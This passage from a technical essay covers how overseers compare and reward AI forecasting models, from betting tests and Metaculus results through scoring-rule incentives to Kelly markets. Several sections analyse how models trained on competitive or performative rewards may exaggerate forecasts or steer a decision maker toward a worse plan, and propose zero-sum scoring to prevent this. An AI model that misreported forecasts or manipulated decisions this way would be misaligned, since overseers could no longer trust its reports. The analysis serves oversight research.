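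In the first week at the hospital network, A gave a busy week an 80% chance and B gave it 40%. A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.32 if the week is busy and worse by 0.48 if it is quiet. The fund is multiplied by 1 + 0.25 × 0.32/0.48 = 1.17 after a busy week and by 0.75 after a quiet one. If the true chance of a busy week is 60%, the models have the same expected score and the fund stays level on average. If the true chance is lower, B has the better expected score and the fund shrinks on average. Over the three weeks, the fund grows to 1.49, compared with a likelihood ratio of 4.5.

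If A never has the better expected score, the fund has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. This bound holds even if neither model is well informed and the process behind the outcomes changes at any time.

The test needs more questions if the overseer doesn't assume an informed model. When the truth and A's forecast are 70% and B's forecast is 50%, the fund takes about 140 questions on average to reach 20, even with the best fixed stake of 25%, while the likelihood ratio takes 36. With 55% and 50%, they take about 2,400 and 600. The likelihood ratio is faster in the first case because it only has to separate a true chance of 70% from one of 50%. To show that A has the better Brier score, the overseer has to rule out every chance up to 60%, the midpoint between the forecasts. With a stake of 50% in the same case, the fund would tend to shrink even though A is the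 better model.

A fund of 20 shows only that A had the better expected score at some point. Suppose A is better in winter and B is better by a wider margin for the rest of the year. A test that starts in December could reach 20 in A's favour by spring, and a hospital that then relied on A all year would get worse forecasts than if it had used B. Choe and Ramdas argue that we rarely believe one of two unrelated forecasters is at least as good as the other every time, so rejecting that idea tells us little. They think the test is better suited to comparing two versions from the same developer, one of which uses more data.

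Their own method estimates the average difference in expected score so far. It gives a 95% confidence sequence, a range that is recalculated after each question, with a 95% chance that it contains the true average at every point in the record. In the hospital example, the range would first favour A and later move towards B. The corresponding betting test uses a cutoff of 40 instead of 20 because the overseer is watching for a win by either model.

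Choe and Ramdas don't assume that outcomes are independent or that the models' relative skill stays constant, but their main results require scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. The Brier score meets this requirement, and the log score does too if the overseer limits the range of forecasts. If forecasts must stay between 1% and 99%, the two models' log scores on a question can differ by at most 4.6 nats. Choe and Ramdas also offer a method that doesn't require bounded scores, but its guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample.

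An overseer who has good reason to think that one model is informed should use the likelihood ratio. For two AI models of unknown quality, the confidence sequence seems safer, but it will probably require several times as many questions.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The longest-running live comparison pits AI bots against professional human forecasters on Metaculus. The head-to-head score for a question that resolves "yes" is

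$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}},$$

which is 100 times the difference in log scores. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score favours the professionals.

In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 scored questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the bot team by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio that the average score would produce over 100 questions.

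| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Professionals' lead over 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 81,000 to 1 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 7,300 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 49 million to 1 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 500 million to 1 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | 1.3 to 1 |

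The result for the last quarter of 2024 shows that a large ratio can be inconclusive. A lead of 7,300 to 1 would be overwhelming if one of the teams were informed, but the 95% interval includes zero. The scores varied so much between questions that a different set could have reversed the result. Metaculus calculates these intervals with a weighted paired t-test on log scores, which doesn't assume that either team is informed.

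The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was clear by either measure, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. In summer 2026, the remaining gap (p = 0.935, reported by Wilson) and the change since spring (p = 0.784) were both well within the range of chance, but the improvement since mid-2025 is too large to be due to chance.

Detecting the remaining gap would take far more questions than a season provides. The width of the intervals suggests that about 34 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points in the conditions of 2025. In the conditions of spring 2026, the same chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would require about 1,650 questions, or some 17 seasons, and a gap of 0.26 points would require around 38,000. An overseer choosing between two strong models may face gaps this small, and should probably then choose on cost or speed instead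 of waiting for a verdict.

An average near zero can also hide differences between questions. In spring 2026, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and led by 3.5 on numerical ones, although both samples were small. The average also depended on which bots were included. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters cancelled most of the progress since 2025.

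### The dispute over ForecastBench

The parity result that ForecastBench announced in July 2026 comes from a weaker design, because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions. ForecastBench adjusts for this by estimating how hard each question was. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, and it measures their difficulty by the market's squared error. The other half come from data series such as share prices.

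The best system, from Cassi AI, was ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. In a test of equal accuracy, its one-sided p-value was 0.41, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The data therefore couldn't separate these systems from the superforecasters, but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. ForecastBench says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

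Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. In its earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), superforecasters also raised concerns that adjusting between different sets of questions adds uncertainty and that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

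ForecastBench had listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Dominus tested whether the humans had benefited from an easier mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their Brier score relative to the market by only 0.0006, in their favour. The humans' result still depends on just 57 resolved market questions, and the correction can't show how well they would have done as a team.

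Dominus also found that the published index is a poor measure of progress over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered every entrant's index under the formula used.

Most of the AI systems did less well in the comparison with the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 had significantly worse scores than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. The adjusted scores in this test use the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the price that the forecasters had been shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, so even an exact copy of the price shown would tend to score worse than the market. On the published index,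 204 of 273 entries did no better than such a copy.

The Forecasting Research Institute defends the newer price as the right reference because systems in the tournament have tools and could look it up. It had also disclosed that access to the price improved the models' forecasts, and it publishes a separate leaderboard without that help. Dominus accepts this and mainly criticizes how others report the results.

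Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the newer price in tests without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, which is a fair argument for reading these values uncorrected. Cassi's index is 5.67 points higher than if it had repeated the price shown, and more than 4 points higher than if it had repeated the newer one. Unless Cassi was lucky, its score therefore doesn't fit well with Good Judgment's suspicion that the top systems merely gather market prices. In Murphy's smaller backtest, however, Cassi beat the price on market questions by only 0.6 points, which was not significant, while Murphy's own system beat the price by 3.7 points.

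Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers. The Federal Reserve schedules only eight decisions a year, so the test, which began with the November 2024 decision, covers too few to support a firm conclusion.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus results support the claim that they equal the best humans more directly than ForecastBench does, because both teams answered the same questions in the same season. An overseer comparing two current models can also give them the same questions over the same period, and so needs no difficulty adjustment or two-year-old baseline.

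## Rewarding models for outscoring a rival

So far, the comparison has only measured forecasts that the models would have made anyway. Once the result decides a reward, a model may earn more by reporting something other than its belief. The model doesn't have to plan this, because training reinforces whatever earned more. An overseer therefore needs to check which forecast earns the highest expected reward.

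### Paying the difference in scores

The simplest reward for A is its own log score minus B's. B receives the same amount with the opposite sign, so the rewards add up to zero, and A's total is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If A believes the chance of a busy week is *q* and reports *r*, and B reports *s*, A expects

$$q\ln r+(1-q)\ln(1-r)\;-\;\big[q\ln s+(1-q)\ln(1-s)\big].$$

A can't change the part in brackets, because B's forecast doesn't depend on A's. The rest is A's ordinary expected log score, which is highest when *r* = *q*.

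In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) extended this to larger groups by rewarding each forecaster with its own score minus the average score of the others. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out that honesty remains optimal even if a forecaster thinks its rivals know more. Subtracting the rival's score is essential. Suppose the overseer instead multiplied A's score by B's forecast, and A believed that B always gives 100% to events that happen and 0% to those that don't. A would then expect to be rewarded only when the event happened, so it would do best to report 100%, however likely it thought the event was.

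The argument covers one question at a time. If B learns from A's earlier forecasts, A might accept a small loss now to mislead B later. The overseer can prevent this by hiding all forecasts until the contest ends and showing the models only the outcomes.

### Paying only the winner

Many contests give a single prize to the forecaster with the best total score. Suppose a contest has one question, models A and B both believe the event has a 60% chance of happening, and B reports 60%. If A also reports 60%, they tie and A wins half the time. If A reports 61%, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Reporting 100% wins just as often, so A has no incentive to keep the exaggeration small.

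The distortion can be much larger when beliefs differ. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and its rival reports 90%. By the first forecaster's own estimate, an honest report of 80% has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen, while any report above 90% has an 80% chance. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which the true probability is 50%, three forecasters believe 10%, 50% and 90%, and the one who correctly believes 50% can't win by reporting it.

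*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that forecasters who care about beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, which can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. People do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and chosen the submission with the best chance of a prize.

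The cutoff of 20 doesn't solve this. Suppose A wins a prize if it leads by 20 to 1 after five weeks, B forecasts 50% every week, and A's actual estimate is 70%. A can't win by forecasting 70%, because even five busy weeks would give it a lead of only 5.4 to 1. If it forecasts 99% instead, five busy weeks would give it a lead of 30 to 1, and by A's own estimate there is a 17% chance of that happening. The cutoff limits how often an ignorant model can beat an informed one that reports honestly, but it doesn't give either model an incentive to report honestly.

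Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead gains by being too cautious. This contradicts the common view that misreporting stops helping when there are many questions. For example, suppose A knows which outcome of each question has a 90% chance, and B always says 50%. If A reports 90%, it has the better total log score as long as the less likely outcome occurs on fewer than 27% of the questions. If A reports 70%, that limit rises to almost 40%. Over ten questions, reporting 70% instead of 90% raises A's chance of winning from 93% to 99%, although it lowers A's expected score. Monroe and colleagues prove a similar result for the Brier score that holds for any large number of questions.

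They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks it could win and neither can predict the other's forecasts or the outcomes well. Two similar models in a fairly short contest might meet these conditions, but a strong model facing a weak one over a long record probably would not.

### What the repairs cost

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for awarding a single prize can make honesty strictly best only if the rule involves chance. Without chance, there are only finitely many ways to assign the prize across the possible outcomes, but a model can choose from infinitely many forecasts, so some false forecast must sometimes do as well as the honest one.

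Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. With two models and one question, A wins with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(\text{B's Brier score}-\text{A's Brier score}).$$

In the first week at the hospital network, A gave a busy week a probability of 80% and B gave it 40%. A's chance of winning the lottery is 66% if the week is busy and 26% if it is quiet. As before, honesty is optimal because A can change only its own score.

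However, luck decides much of the result. If the true chance of an event is 70%, A forecasts 70% and B forecasts 50%, A wins only 52% of the time. Basing a single lottery on the average over many questions doesn't change this. Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The better forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but this version guarantees honesty only if the forecasters regard the questions as unrelated.

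Frongillo and colleagues instead draw the winner once, giving A a chance of

$$\frac{e^{\eta S_A}}{e^{\eta S_A}+e^{\eta S_B}},$$

where each *S* is a model's total score, with 1 minus the Brier score for each question. A small η makes the chance respond slowly to the scores, so no forecast worth making is more than 4η from the model's belief. The formula is close to Kavaler and Smorodinsky's score *f*/(*f* + *g*), which uses log scores and η = 1. That value is too large for honesty. On a single question where A believes 90% and B says 50%, A's chance of such a prize is 59.5% if it reports 90% and 60% if it reports 100%.

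The table shows how many questions each method needs to give the better model a 90% chance of winning the prize. As before, the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are 70% and 50%.

| Who gets the prize | Is honesty optimal? | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best total Brier score | No | 35, if both are honest anyway |
| One lottery on the average score | Yes | Never reaches 90% |
| Most lotteries won | Yes, if questions are unrelated | About 1,030 |
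| Frongillo and colleagues' draw, η = 0.0025 | To within one point | About 22,000 |

The last method is better suited to large contests, because the number of questions that guarantees a good winner grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. With the separate lotteries, it grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters.

Even more questions are needed when the questions are related. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to questions that are each strongly related to a limited number of others. If the related groups contain *b* questions, the number required grows with *b*², so asking about 20 hospitals that fill up together could multiply it by 400. Counting each week as one question, as in the earlier example, avoids most of this increase.

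The log score works in Witkowski and colleagues' lotteries only if the overseer limits the range of forecasts and rescales the scores, because otherwise a model's chance of winning could fall below zero. Lichtendahl and Winkler instead propose a joint scoring rule, based on sharing business between the forecasters, that makes honesty optimal by encouraging them to cooperate. Their rule seems a poor fit for an overseer who relies on two models to check each other.

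*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* analyzes contests in which the closest estimate of a quantity wins, and finds that competitors exaggerate their private information in a way that makes the crowd's forecast more accurate. This helps someone who only wants a good combined forecast, but an overseer who wants to know which model is better informed needs the honest forecasts.

Witkowski and colleagues explain that organizers like single prizes because they attract publicity and save on transaction costs. Neither reason applies to training an AI model, where a developer can easily reward every forecast, so the obvious choice is to reward the model on each question by the difference between its score and its rival's. The problem with single prizes could return when the developer picks one model to deploy, because a model trying to be deployed would be competing for a single prize.

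### When a forecast changes the outcome

All of these arguments assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event. Forecasts that do are called performative predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published, but a forecast of about 97% has the best expected log score, even though publishing it makes the chance of a run 94%. The expected score is −0.25 for that forecast and −0.33 for an honest 10%, so the AI is rewarded for making a run more likely.

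Even when only one forecast would be accurate, a proper score can favour a different one. Suppose a forecast of 80% would be accurate, and each 10 points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 2 points. A forecast of 90% then gets the best expected Brier score. It raises the true chance to only 82%, so it is 8 points too high, but it also makes the event slightly more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it.

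Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this problem in some situations, and that under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. For yes/no questions, they can design scores that make the error arbitrarily small, but these scores must make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, which would make them hard to train with. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with simple, made-up responses to the forecast, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common.

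Training a model only on past events may not prevent this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) notes that such a model might still choose forecasts by their expected score once it can influence events. A developer who keeps whichever models score best could also unintentionally select for models that influence events.

Rewarding a model for outscoring a rival can reduce the incentive. In the example where a forecast of 80% is accurate, suppose readers respond to the average of two published forecasts and B forecasts 80%. If A forecasts 90%, the true chance rises to 81%, and A's expected Brier score is worse than B's by 0.008. A gains no advantage from the event becoming more predictable, because B benefits too, and A scores worse because its forecast is less accurate.

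### Forecasts that guide a decision

Forecasts often change events by changing what someone decides to do. The decision maker can then ask what would happen under each option, but this creates a new opportunity for manipulation. Suppose a hospital has a 50% chance of meeting its waiting-time target under plan 1 and a 25% chance under plan 2. It asks one model about both plans, chooses the plan with the higher forecast, and scores the forecast for that plan.

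If the model reports honest probabilities, the hospital chooses plan 1 and the model's expected log score is −0.69. If it reports 20% for plan 1 and 25% for plan 2, the hospital chooses plan 2 and the expected score rises to −0.56. The model gets a better score by steering the hospital to the worse plan, because that plan's result is easier to predict. Hudson takes these numbers from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the best-looking option. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the overseer doesn't have to build its own preferences into the score.

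Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring with two or more forecasters solves this problem if all of them know the true probabilities under every option. Each forecaster receives its own score for the chosen option minus the average score of the others, and the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best option and all forecasters report honestly about that option.

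The proof is short. An honest forecaster who knows the truth expects at least as good a score as its rivals on any option, so its expected reward is never negative. Since the rewards add up to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. That leaves two kinds of harmful lie to rule out:

1. Suppose someone overstates plan 2 so that it looks better than plan 1 really is. The hospital chooses plan 2 on the strength of that forecast. A rival can then report honestly about plan 2 without changing the choice, and expects a positive reward.
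2. Suppose B says that plan 1 has only a 20% chance. A can report the true 50%, which makes the hospital choose plan 1, and expects to gain 0.22 nats at B's expense.

Either lie lets a rival earn more than zero, so neither can occur in equilibrium. Hudson also proves that zero-sum scoring is the only symmetric kind that works, so developers are unlikely to get the property without deliberately building it in.

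The theorem allows some inaccurate forecasts for options the decision maker doesn't choose, because nobody scores those forecasts. The hospital can make honesty strictly optimal for all the plans it would accept by sometimes picking among them at random. With two forecasters, it can also average their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, provided its preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

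The assumption about information is much harder to satisfy. The forecasters must know a lot and must know the same things, whereas an overseer usually compares two models because they may know different things. For example, suppose both A and B know that plan 1 has a 50% chance. The chance under plan 2 is really 40%, which A knows, while B believes it is 25%. If both are honest, the hospital chooses plan 1 and A gains nothing. If A says 51% for plan 2, it steers the hospital towards the plan it knows more about, and it expects to gain 0.03 nats because its false forecast is still better than B's. Hudson names weaker information assumptions as future work.

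Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and probabilities from a randomly generated neural network. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. A model trained without a rival became more accurate about the chosen action, but its accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results also levelled off early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

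In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than training that no longer rewarded influence. Because it worked despite the small differences between the predictions, the result is mild evidence that the method can tolerate some disagreement, but two copies of one small network are a very different case from two language models with different sources.

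### Training language models on resolved questions

Developers already train language models on the outcomes of real events, usually without a separate rival. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score to reward a 14-billion-parameter model. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early work of this kind improved Brier scores by 5–10%, and warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. One likely reason is that models can memorize the answers to resolved questions they see repeatedly.

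Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scores as rewards. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and tested it on 965 others. These are the results for the two most familiar scores:

| Training reward | Average log score | Average Brier score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.559 | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
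| Log score | −0.513 | 0.165 | 4.3 points |
| Brier score | −0.519 | 0.165 | 5.7 points |

Training with either reward improved the model by much more than the difference between the two rewards. At these averages, the model trained on log scores would typically lead the original model by 20 to 1 after about 66 questions, but would need about 570 to gain the same lead over the model trained on Brier scores. The comparison used only one training run for each of the five rewards, so the small differences could be partly due to chance.

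The training method resembles a zero-sum contest, although all the competing forecasts come from the same model. For each question, the model produced eight forecasts, and each forecast's reward was its score minus the average of all eight, so the rewards add up to zero. This reward equals seven eighths of the difference between the forecast's score and the average of the other seven, so the incentive to be honest stays the same.

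A common variant also divides the rewards by their spread within the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can remove a proper score's incentive to give honest forecasts. With large groups, the training behaves as if the probability of each outcome were divided by the spread of the model's scores when that outcome occurs. Suppose the right forecast is 80% and the model's forecasts vary slightly around it. Their scores vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and training pushes the model towards 94%. In the paper's experiments, dividing by the spread worsened both the Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only correct answers would have missed the problem.

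Without that step, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast 1,028 events at several dates before each one resolved. On later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. These questions can have many outcomes, so the scores are higher than for yes/no questions. To find the source of the gain, the researchers gave different models the same articles. Better articles improved the scores by 0.011 to 0.016, and better use of the same articles by about 0.06. The trained model still trailed the market's forecast by 0.40 nats per question, compared with 0.73 before training.

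Outcomes are also a noisy training signal, since a poor argument can precede a correct forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for single outcomes can teach it to produce reasoning that merely rationalizes them. The model's forecasts may become more accurate without its explanations becoming more trustworthy.

No published study appears to have tested zero-sum training between separate language models at large scale. The studies of resolved questions can't substitute for such a test, because a forecast can't influence an event that is already over. A proper test would need two models with different information and a decision maker who acts on their forecasts.

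## Letting models bet against each other

The overseer could reward each model with the difference between the two log scores, or give both models coins and let them bet against each other. If the models size their bets by a rule called Kelly betting, their wealth follows the same likelihoods that the overseer would otherwise have to calculate.

### How wealth follows likelihood

In 1956, J. L. Kelly worked out how a gambler with private information can make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. The answer is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth at every bet. Suppose a contract pays one coin if the coming week is busy and costs *m* coins. A Kelly bettor who gives a busy week a probability of *p* stakes this share of its wealth:

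$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}\ \text{ on a busy week if } p>m, \qquad \frac{m-p}{m}\ \text{ on a quiet week if } p<m.$$

Suppose A and B have 50 coins each, and A gives a busy week a 70% chance while B gives it 50%. At a price of 0.6, A stakes a quarter of its coins (12.5) on a busy week and B stakes a sixth (8.3) on a quiet one. These bets match because, at that price, the busy side risks 60 coins for every 40 on the quiet side. The winner takes the loser's stake, so A ends up with 58.3 of the 100 coins if the week is busy and 37.5 if it is quiet.

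In general, a busy week multiplies a model's wealth by *p*/*m* and a quiet week multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). Both models face the same price *m*, so it cancels out of the ratio of their wealth. Each outcome therefore multiplies that ratio by the ratio of the probabilities the models gave that outcome. If the models start with equal wealth, A's share of the coins is its likelihood divided by the sum of both likelihoods, which is Kavaler and Smorodinsky's score *f*/(*f* + *g*). After the busy week above, A's share is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58.3%.

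With the forecasts from the hospital network's first three weeks, the betting would have gone like this:

| Week | A's coins before | Price of "busy" | A's stake | B's stake | Outcome | A's coins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.60 | 25.0 on busy | 16.7 on quiet | Busy | 66.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 0.40 | 16.7 on quiet | 11.1 on busy | Quiet | 77.8 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 0.86 | 23.9 on busy | 4.0 on quiet | Busy | 81.8 |

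A ends with 82% of the coins, which matches its earlier score. The cutoff of 20 to 1 means holding 95.2% of the coins. By Ville's inequality, an uninformed model has at most a 5% chance of ever holding that many against an informed rival, provided both follow the Kelly rule.

### What an overseer can read from a Kelly market

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that the price in a market of Kelly bettors is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' forecasts. Wealth moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability between hypotheses. The auctioneer only matches bets, so the losing model, not the overseer, bears the whole loss.

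The price can itself be used as a forecast. For two models that start with equal wealth, it is the weighted average described earlier, which never falls more than 0.69 nats behind the better model. With more traders, the gap is at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the best trader's starting share of the wealth. For 100 traders who start with equal wealth, that is 4.6 nats.

In one of the paper's simulations, 100 traders kept fixed, randomly chosen forecasts and bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the traders who forecast about two thirds were the richest, and the distribution of wealth matched what a Bayesian would believe after the same 15 outcomes. The market price had adjusted to the outcomes even though no trader had changed their forecast. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated contests in which forecasting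 models carried their wealth from one game into the next. After 50 rounds, the Kelly method had or tied for the best accuracy in 108 of 110 scenarios.

A model's wealth grows in the long run only if its forecasts are better than the price. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, write the expected growth per bet as

$$D(p^*\,\|\,m)-D(p^*\,\|\,p),$$

where *p*\* is the true probability and *D* is the expected log score that a forecaster gives up by not reporting the truth. If the true chance and A's forecast are both 70% and the price is 0.6, A gains about 0.022 nats per bet. As A gets richer, the price moves towards its forecast and the gain shrinks.

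An overseer who knows a model's wealth and stake can calculate its forecast, but only if the model bets by the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable in a large market but not in one with two traders. In the example with forecasts of 70% and 50%, A's expected log wealth is higher if it bets as though its forecast were about 64%, because it then gets a better price. The overseer can remove this incentive by collecting sealed forecasts, having software place the Kelly bets, and rewarding each model for the logarithm of its wealth divided by its rival's. This reward is again the difference in log scores, so a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true forecast.

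### A market maker that pays the log score

Two models that agree have nothing to trade. Even if they disagree, each might reason that its rival would bet only with good information, and stay out. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market that avoids both problems because a patron, here the overseer, pays for information. The market always displays a current forecast, and anyone may replace it. A trader who changes the forecast from *r*₀ to *r*₁ receives

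$$b\,\big[\ln r_1(\text{outcome})-\ln r_0(\text{outcome})\big]$$

once the question resolves, where *b* sets the size of the stakes. In effect, each trader collects its own log score and pays the log score of the forecast it replaced. Suppose *b* is 100 coins and the overseer opens the market at 50%.

| | If the week is busy | If the week is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A moves the forecast from 50% to 70% | +33.6 | −51.1 |
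| B moves it from 70% to 60% | −15.4 | +28.8 |
| Overseer's total payment | 18.2 | −22.3 |

The overseer pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, because the payments for the changes in between cancel out. If the last forecast is worse than the first, the overseer makes money. If the first forecast is 50%, the overseer can lose at most *b* ln 2, or 69 coins, on a question, however many models trade and however often.

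This arrangement is equivalent to an automated dealer in contracts that pay one coin each. If the dealer has sold *x* contracts on a busy week and *y* on a quiet one, its price for a busy week is

$$\frac{e^{x/b}}{e^{x/b}+e^{y/b}}.$$

To move the price from 0.5 to 0.7, A buys 84.7 contracts for 51.1 coins. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move and the information more expensive.

The price is the forecast of whoever traded last, and it becomes a consensus once nobody wants to change it. A model that trades only once should report its honest belief, since it can't affect the forecast it replaces. The overseer also gets a dated forecast from every trade. B's profit on a question is *b* times the logarithm of its likelihood ratio against A, but B saw A's forecast first. If both know that the chance is 70%, A earns 8.2 coins on average for moving the price to 70% and B earns nothing. An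 overseer who wants to compare the models by profit should at least randomize the trading order for each question.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the log score has a further advantage when questions share a cause. The overseer could let models bet on any combination of busy and quiet hospitals, and for the same *b* the maximum expected cost would be no higher than for separate bets on each hospital. A bet that hospital 1 will be busy if hospital 2 is busy would also leave the forecast for hospital 2 unchanged, which no other scoring rule guarantees. The remaining obstacle is that computing the prices can become intractable with many hospitals.

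### Wagering without a patron

Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, which pays each forecaster its own score minus the average of the others' scores, already works as a bet that needs no outside money. It requires everyone to stake the same amount. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended it to unequal wagers. Each model *i* submits a forecast and a wager *mᵢ*, and receives back

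$$m_i\left(1+s_i-\frac{\sum_j m_j s_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right),$$

where *s* is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. If A and B wager 50 coins each and forecast 80% and 40%, their scores after a busy week are 0.96 and 0.64, so A gets back 58 coins and B gets 42. After a quiet week, A gets 38 and B gets 62. The payouts always add up to the wagers, so the models bear all the losses.

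This design has no market price, but the overseer sees every forecast and wager and can average the forecasts however it likes. Lambert and colleagues prove that a model maximizing its expected coins does best by forecasting honestly and gains nothing by splitting its wager among several accounts. They also prove that essentially no other rule combines these properties with balanced payouts and equal treatment of everyone. Lambert, Langford and colleagues later called the version with the Brier score "Brier betting" and derived it from a modified form of racetrack betting in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014).

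The log score has no lower limit, so it doesn't fit this formula, and a model's wealth no longer follows its likelihood. After the busy week above, A holds 58% of the coins, compared with 67% in a Kelly market. A model also can't win more than it wagered, and one that avoids forecasts of 0% and 100% always gets some of its wager back.

A model can even gain wealth without knowing anything about the event it forecasts. Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014), in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that whenever other participants disagree, someone can guarantee a profit by forecasting a value in between. If a third model joins A and B with a wager of 50 coins and forecasts 60%, it makes 1.3 coins whether the week is busy or quiet. It needs only a rough idea of what A and B will forecast. This strategy earns nothing under Kelly betting, because a bettor who copies the market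 price makes no bets.

The proof of honesty also assumes that learning one model's wager would not change another model's estimate of the outcome. Suppose B can predict with certainty whether a week will be busy or quiet, and wagers 100 coins before a busy week but only 10 before a quiet one. A estimates a 50% chance of each and always wagers 50 coins. A's score then counts four times as much in busy weeks as in quiet ones, so A does best by forecasting an 80% chance of a busy week. The overseer can prevent this by requiring fixed wagers.

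### Wagers as a measure of expected advantage

Fixing the wagers discards something the overseer might want to know, namely which questions a model thinks it understands better than its rivals do. Lambert and colleagues' rule doesn't reveal much about this either, because a model that expects to beat the average should wager as much as it can and any other model should wager nothing. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, changed the payout to

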